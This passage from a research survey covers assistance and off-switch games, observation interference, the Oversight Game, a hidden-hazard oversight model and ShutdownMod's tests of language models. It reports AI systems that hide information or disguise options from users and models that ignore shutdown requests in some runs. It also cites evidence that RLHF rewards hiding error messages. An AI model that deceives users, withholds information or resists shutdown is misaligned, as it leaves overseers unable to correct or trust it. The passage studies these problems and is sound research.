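|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

This is a rescaled version of Garber and colleagues' table, with three values changed to break a tie. In their version, an R with two messages could earn as much by waiting every time as by bypassing H, so the example does not quite prove their claim.

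| Number of messages R can choose from | R's best policy | Expected payoff | Best payoff if R always waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (so it conveys nothing) | Always waits | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | Runs C at once, waits with A and B | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| 3 | Always waits | 3.58 | 3.58 |

With no useful messages, H agrees to run the program only on computer 4, where every program works. With two messages, R can tell her whether it has A or B, which lets her run A on computer 1 and B on computer 2. If R also waited when it had C, it would have to use the same message for C as for A or B, and H would misjudge some cases. R therefore runs C without waiting. If A and B were rarer but their gains and losses were proportionally larger, the same policy would still be best. Adding a second message could therefore cut R's waiting from every time to almost never.

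Letting H send more information can also make R wait either more or less often. In another of the paper's games, R waits 20% of the time if H can't send any information, and 40% of the time if H can choose between two messages. If H can report everything she sees, R never needs to wait.

Nayebi's agent ranks deference above its task, so it waits in all these games. If R can't communicate, waiting lowers the payoff in the first file example from 7/4 to 1. But Nayebi's version of the game lets R send messages, so R can report the type of code and wait for H's decision, which raises the payoff to 2. R could satisfy the truthfulness utility by saying nothing, so its reason for reporting the type of code comes from the task.

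### Limits of a single round

Every result so far concerns a game that ends after one decision. In a longer game, H's answers would also teach R what she knows. Suppose she returned with new files to delete on the same computer. Her first answer to a request about modern code would reveal which version she had. R would then know everything relevant that she knew and would no longer need to wait. A longer game might also let H repair a mistake or switch R off after seeing what it had done.

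As in the original game, R loses nothing by asking. The results also describe the best possible pair of policies, which real players may never find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large game. The calculation is much easier if H ignores R's waiting, because R then only has to find the best reply to her fixed rule. The paper does not study an H who makes random mistakes. Its examples show that shared goals and a rational human do not guarantee that R will wait, but it leaves open how often a real assistant would have a reason to bypass its user.

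### Hiding information from H for her own benefit

If R controls what H sees, it can affect her decisions without touching the off-switch. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that shares H's goals would ever use this control to hide something from her. It studies full assistance games, which can last many steps and in which both players may see only part of the state.

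An action by R counts as interfering with H's observations if R could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but left H better informed. One observation leaves H better informed than another if she could produce the second from the first herself, by adding noise or leaving part of it out.

If R has no private information, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, R installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. H can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If R turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. The optimal R therefore turns logging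 on, which shows H when the installation has failed. By contrast, earlier work cited in the paper found that RLHF can give a model an incentive to hide error messages, because people rate its work more highly when they can't see them.

R may have to interfere with what H sees if it has private information and no other way to pass it on. Suppose H looks at a list of ten versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics processors. Only some versions are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. R knows which are compatible, but it can't send her a message and can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that any version H picks will work. If four versions were available and only one was compatible, she would succeed 25% of the time by picking at random from those four, and every time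 with the shortened list.

Each removal counts as interference, because the full list contains everything in the shortened one. But if H knows R's policy, the shortened list is more useful to her, since she can infer that every version on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, which accounts for what H can infer from knowing the policy. They prove that every game has an optimal policy pair in which R's policy does not interfere in this second sense. They also prove that R never needs to take an interfering action if it can tell H everything it knows without any loss of reward. In practice, H needs time to read messages and may misunderstand them.

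Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because an H who knows R's policy can still form accurate beliefs. R's interference may leave her less certain, but the probabilities she assigns will be correct on average. This reason is weaker if she doesn't know the policy. In the CUDA example, she makes the right choice even if she takes the list at face value, but she then wrongly believes the missing versions are unavailable.

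A second reason for R to interfere is to find out what H wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing and differ only in processor brand. She cares a little about the brand and a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processing. R will later have to choose between a graphics computer and an ordinary one for her. If R makes one of the present options look like a graphics computer, her choice will show which type she prefers.

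Suppose that getting the brand she prefers is worth 1, getting the right type later is worth 10, and R has no idea which type or brand she likes. If R shows her the real options, she gets 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. If R disguises one of them, she gets the right brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, but R chooses the right type later, which brings the total to 10.5. Disguising an option looks much more like deception than removing entries from a list does, because R shows her an option that does not exist.

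R gains from the disguise only if H chooses the option she likes best instead of using her choice to send a signal. R has no incentive to use the disguise if H can tell it which type she prefers. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking her about every decision would be burdensome, though a single question would be enough in this example.

The third reason is that H may choose better with less detail, even when neither player has private information. For example, she has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. R can show her either a manual with the exact values or a summary that only identifies the better setting. If she reads the summary, she knows that the better setting is worth 4 on average.

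If H is noisily rational with β = 1, she picks the better setting 98% of the time after reading the summary. After reading the manual, she picks it almost every time when the better setting is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The summary gives an expected reward of 3.93 and the manual 3.86. If her choices are much noisier (β = 10), the manual gives more, 2.60 compared with 2.39 for the summary. Emmons and colleagues would write this β as 0.1 because they multiply by β instead of dividing. The result therefore depends on how noisy her choices are and on the assumption that she chooses less reliably when she learns that little is at stake, even though she knows which setting is better.

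Emmons and colleagues simulated a similar trade-off with five products, each worth the sum of two scores between 0 and 1. H saw the first score of every product, R saw the second score of some, and R could hide products from her. When R saw no scores, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more scores R saw, the more products it had reason to hide. When H chose almost at random and R saw two scores, R did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her. By calculation, this raises the expected payoff from 1 to about 1.21. When H was more rational, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. The simulation used one simple model of human choice and no real people.

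Assistants that search the web and return only a summary already decide what their users see. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. This would work well for the list of CUDA versions, where H could ask to see the missing entries. But disclosure would defeat the purpose of the disguised computer, because once H knew that the graphics option was not real, her choice would no longer reveal which type she preferred.

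## Models that join asking, learning and shutdown

The basic assistance game has no off-switch, the off-switch game ends after a single decision, and in models where the agent calculates the value of a question, H cannot stop it. Two recent models come closer to combining asking, learning and shutdown. In *The Oversight Game*, R decides at every step whether to act alone or ask H, who may then correct it or shut it down. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), H privately knows what she wants, and R privately knows whether the action it proposes is dangerous.

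| Model | What the players know | Can R ask? | Does R infer H's preferences? | Can H switch R off? | Cost of asking | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | H knows θ, and both see the world | Only if a question is among its actions | Yes, from what she does | No | None, unless the designer adds one | Many |
| REVOIR, the agent that asks by value of information | H knows what she wants | Yes | Yes, from what she says | No | A penalty per question | Many |
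| Off-switch game | H knows what the action is worth | Yes, by waiting | Only from her one decision | Yes, if R waits | None | One |
| Partially observable off-switch game | Each sees part of the state | Yes, by waiting | Only from her one decision | Yes, if R waits | None | One |
| *The Oversight Game* | Both see the whole state | Yes | No | Yes, if R asks | Set by the designer | Many |
| Tong | H knows θ, and R knows whether its proposal is hazardous | Yes | Yes, from how she responds when it asks | Yes, if R asks, for one round | 100 in the main example | One, with partial results for many |

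### A layer of oversight around a finished agent

Overman and Bayati start with a trained agent whose policy stays fixed. At every step, the policy proposes an action. R then either plays, carrying out the action on its own, or asks. At the same time, H chooses whether to trust R or oversee it.

| | H trusts | H oversees |
|---|---|---|
| R plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
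| R asks | The proposed action goes ahead | H can keep the action, replace it or shut R down |

H therefore has no power over R unless R asks. Overman and Bayati chose this design because they have in mind systems that people cannot easily interrupt by force, and because they want to isolate R's own reasons for asking. They are concerned more about people who trust the machine too much or can't keep up with its decisions than about a machine that resists its overseers.

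The off-switch game is a special case of this model with one decision, in which H always oversees and can only allow the action or switch R off. But in the general model R has no beliefs about θ, so it asks only where its rewards make asking worthwhile, not because it is uncertain about what H wants.

### When more autonomy cannot harm the human

The main theorem applies to potential games, in which a single function Φ keeps track of both players' incentives. If one player changes its policy and the other does not, the first player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's expected reward then has two parts:

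V_R = Φ(π_R, π_H) + W_R(π_H)

V_H = Φ(π_R, π_H) + W_H(π_R)

Here π_R and π_H are the policies of R and H. W_R depends only on H's policy and W_H only on R's, so neither R nor H can affect their own W.

The theorem also assumes that asking is a burden. If R switches from asking to playing in some state, W_H must not fall. So H gets no benefit from R's questions beyond what Φ already includes.

Under these conditions, if R gains by playing in a state where it would otherwise have asked, H cannot lose. H's policy is unchanged, so W_R is unchanged too, and R's whole gain must come from Φ. H's reward also contains Φ, which rises by the same amount, and W_H does not fall, so her total cannot fall. The result also covers a series of such changes, as long as each one benefits R.

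Suppose R gains 2 by playing instead of asking. If this saves H time worth 1 to her, she gains 2 + 1 = 3. But if she also relies on R's questions to keep track of what it is doing, and this is worth 5 to her, W_H changes by 1 − 5 = −4, so she loses 2 while R gains 2.

If the game has no potential function, R's gain may be unrelated to H's. Suppose R earns credit for finishing quickly, so the proposed action is worth 4 more to R than H's correction is. For H, the correction is worth 4 more than the action. If H would oversee, R gains 4 by playing instead of asking, and H loses 4.

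A game with one decision has a potential function only if R and H agree exactly on how much better or worse the correction is than the proposed action, though they may differ over the costs of asking and overseeing. The theorem therefore assumes that R already agrees with H on this comparison, which matters most. Overman and Bayati also describe a version in which H can correct R only by shutting it down, and the action may be worth more to her than to R. By the same test, this version has a potential function only if the action is worth the same to both.

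The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward. Φ is then their expected shared reward, and W_R and W_H are zero. The theorem is trivial in this case, because any change that raises one player's reward raises the other's equally. Whether H actually benefits depends on how well the shared reward captures what she cares about. Overman and Bayati build it from a large penalty for any action on a list of unsafe ones and small penalties for asking and overseeing. R therefore has no reason to ask about an action that would hurt H but is missing from the list.

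With this reward, if any pair of policies is completely safe, some safe pair uses as little asking and overseeing as possible, and neither player can reduce it alone without making harm possible. Corrections may lower the reward from the original task, but if each loses at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For example, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the total loss is at most 10.

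Another advantage of potential games is that players who each improve their own policy by trial and error will approach a Nash equilibrium, but this equilibrium need not be the safe one. It is also an equilibrium for R never to ask and H never to oversee, however dangerous the proposed actions are. If R alone started to ask, H would still trust it, and if H alone started to oversee, R would still play, so either change would only add a penalty.

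A weaker guarantee holds when the players' rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step, a change that benefits R can lower H's expected reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ).

### Experiments in a gridworld and with language models

In the first experiment, R crosses a grid of 10 × 12 squares to reach a goal worth 10. Overman and Bayati trained the base policy on a grid without lava and then put lava in three places along its route. H can recognise an unsafe move but does not know the way to the goal, so when R asks and she oversees, R makes a random safe move. Entering the lava carries a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1. H was a simulated player who learned by trial and error alongside R.

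The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and R still reached the goal. The rates at which R asked and H oversaw each fell from about half of steps to 28.2%. Starting at one half probably helped them avoid the dangerous equilibrium, because each often saw the other cooperate and could learn that cooperating was beneficial.

In a variant, only R was penalized for asking (0.05) and only H for overseeing (0.5). R then asked in about 40% of steps and H oversaw in about 32%, again without any unsafe moves. The weaker guarantee is too loose to explain this success. With κ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows H to lose up to 200, four times the penalty for entering the lava.

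The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, the user is hosting a party at 8 PM and asks R to give smart-lock access to everyone she invited by email. R might misread the guest list, and she has not said when the access should end.

Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a small decision process with about ten states, at most three of them risky. In the party scenario, acting alone has an 80% chance of a penalty of 40 over the guest list and a 75% chance of the same penalty over the end time. Completing the task gives a reward of 30, so never asking has an expected value of 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3, so doing both at every step has an expected value of about −18. Doing both only at the two risky steps raises it to between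 10.5 and 12.6. The paper reports about 21 for this last policy, which does not match its own rewards and penalties.

Two copies of Qwen3, a language model with 30.5 billion parameters, played R and H. Overman and Bayati trained the copies separately on the shared reward, using 114 of the scenarios, and tested them on the other 30. The average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The table shows how often the models asked and oversaw, averaged over ten runs.

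| | Start of training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| R asks at risky steps | About 85% | 99.4% |
| H oversees at risky steps | About 85% | 99.8% |
| R asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| H oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

The models already asked and oversaw at most risky steps, so much of what they learned was when not to. They also had help from their instructions, which told R to ask if a task was ambiguous or an action could be risky, and from the party scenario's description of the second risky step, which included the fact that the user had given no end time. The simulation prevented harm whenever R asked and H oversaw at a risky step, so the experiment did not test an overseer who makes mistakes. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

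### A hazard that only the agent can see

In the Oversight Game, R knows nothing that H does not, but in practice R may have inspected something that H can't. Tong gives the example of a warehouse robot that fetches items from shelves. R's sensors show whether the bracket under a shelf is sound, but H, the floor operator, cannot read them. H knows how she weighs speed against accidents, but R does not. R proposes to fetch an item quickly from the top shelf.

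| What happens | Probability if the bracket is sound | Probability if it is broken | Value to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples and blocks the aisle | 0 | 0.70 | −1,000 |
| R drops the item | 0 | 0.20 | −700 |
| Normal retrieval, some instability later | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Faster retrieval, item slightly misaligned | 0.15 | 0 | +200 |
| Retrieval 30% faster, no problems | 0.80 | 0 | +500 |

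R knows which column of probabilities applies, and H knows the values. The expected value of the retrieval combines the two:

f(θ, ω) = Σ_o P(o | ω) · r(o; θ)

Here ω is the condition of the bracket, o is an outcome and r(o; θ) is the value of o to H. The retrieval is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken.

Both players initially believe the bracket is broken with probability 0.3. H therefore expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Stopping R is worth 0, so she would let it go ahead even if it asked. Asking would also take up time worth 100 to her.

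This time, R knows that the bracket is broken, but it also knows that H would not intervene. The expected result is −940 if R asks and −840 if it doesn't, so it doesn't ask. R is trying to do what is best for H, and H's calculation is correct given what she knows. As in the dangerous equilibrium of the Oversight Game, R does not ask because H would not act on the question.

Suppose instead that both players understand that R asks only when the bracket is broken. H then treats any request as a warning and stops R, so the loss is only the 100 for asking. But R can't be sure that she will stop it, because it gives a probability of 0.5 to her having the values in the table. If she has other values, the retrieval is worth at least 0 to her even if the bracket is broken, and she would let it go ahead.

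Once R sees a broken bracket, asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 more on average than acting alone. The bracket is broken with probability 0.3, so before R inspects the shelf, the plan is worth 0.3 × 320 = 96 more than never asking.

An H who learns nothing from R's requests intervenes only if her probability of a broken bracket is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. If she understands the plan, she can infer from a request that the bracket is broken, so that probability no longer matters. R should then ask about a broken bracket whenever the probability that H has the values in the table is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The avoidable harm occurs when the probability that H has those values is above 0.12 but her probability of a broken bracket is 0.34 or less.

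The plan works only if R doesn't ask too often. If R asked about every retrieval, H would learn nothing about the bracket from a request, so she would again expect a gain of 49 and let R go ahead. A request is the only message R can send in this game. If R could tell H that the bracket was broken, and she believed it, they would not need to agree on what a request meant.

Tong points out that the same problem can arise with software. A coding agent might find that its proposed change would expose a hidden fault and cause login failures, which its non-technical manager could not have foreseen.

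The two thresholds depend on the bracket having only two possible conditions, H having only two possible sets of values, and R's and H's private information being independent. With more possibilities, the players can still find the best plan by comparing every combination of cases in which R asks and cases in which H intervenes.

### Learning to take a request seriously

The gap can close if H and R play repeatedly. Tong studies a version in which θ and ω stay the same from round to round, so H can learn about the hazard from R's requests or the results of its actions.

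If R keeps acting without asking, H sees what happens and updates her belief. The expected number of rounds before she would intervene is between L/η and (L + M)/η. L is how far her belief has to move, measured in log-odds. η is how far one round moves it on average, and M is the furthest a single outcome can move it towards believing there is a hazard.

This formula requires every outcome to be possible both with and without the hazard, so it does not cover the warehouse example. There, if the stack topples or R drops the item, H knows that the bracket is broken. Even a normal retrieval is twice as likely with a broken bracket, so it raises her probability that the bracket is broken from 0.30 to 0.46, above the threshold of 0.34. She would therefore intervene from the second round on if R asked, but only after an expected loss of 840 in the first.

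Less obvious hazards take much longer to notice. Suppose H's belief has to move by the same amount, from 0.30 to 0.34, but the hazard raises the chance of damage only from 10% to 12% per retrieval. The formula then puts the average between 85 and 171 rounds.

R can also teach H by asking only when there is a hazard. Tong assumes that H ignores the first request in the round when R makes it and takes it into account from the next round on. That request therefore prevents nothing and wastes 100. After that, H knows about the hazard and, if she has the values in the table, stops R every time it asks.

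Compared with never asking, this policy is better if the probability that she has those values is above 0.12/γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13. At R's actual estimate of 0.5, the total gain over all rounds is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 840 − 100)/(1 − 0.9) = 2,780

But R could also act alone at first and start asking once H has seen enough to intervene. In the warehouse, she has always seen enough after one round, so a first request that she ignores wastes 100. If she reacted to that request immediately, she would prevent even the first accident. Asking from the start is more useful when the results of R's actions reveal little. Tong does not work out the best way to combine the two methods.

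These results rely on a major simplification. R's actions in one round do not affect the situations it meets later, and a shutdown lasts for only one round. Physical damage does not carry over, although the players' beliefs do, so an accident that teaches H about the hazard does no harm in later rounds.

In a real warehouse, a toppled stack might block the aisle for days or put R out of H's reach. Whether R asks would then affect the state of the warehouse, what both players believe, and H's later opportunities to correct R. Each of these affects the value of the others, so the players cannot work out the best decision one round at a time. Tong has no equivalent of the two thresholds for this case and describes it as the main open problem.

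### Shutdown requests to language models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and tested how seven language models responded. When the models could check who had sent the request, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for one model on one set was 11.7%, which rose to 47.5% when the model could not check.

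These tests do not show whether the theorems apply to language models, because they do not measure what a model is trying to maximise or whether it treats a request as evidence of what people want. A model that stops may simply have learned to follow instructions. The reasons models gave for carrying on included doubts about the request and a wish to finish the task. Biyani and colleagues also tested only what happened after a request arrived, so a model that had persuaded its user not to send one would have counted as compliant. In the off-switch game, R acts earlier, by choosing whether to let H decide.

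In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that existing tests and theorems do not show that an AI system would be hard to shut down before it caused a catastrophe. For Thorstad, the lesson of assistance games is that an agent should take a request to shut down as a sign that continuing may do serious harm. This assumes that the agent cares about that harm and trusts the person making the request to recognise it.
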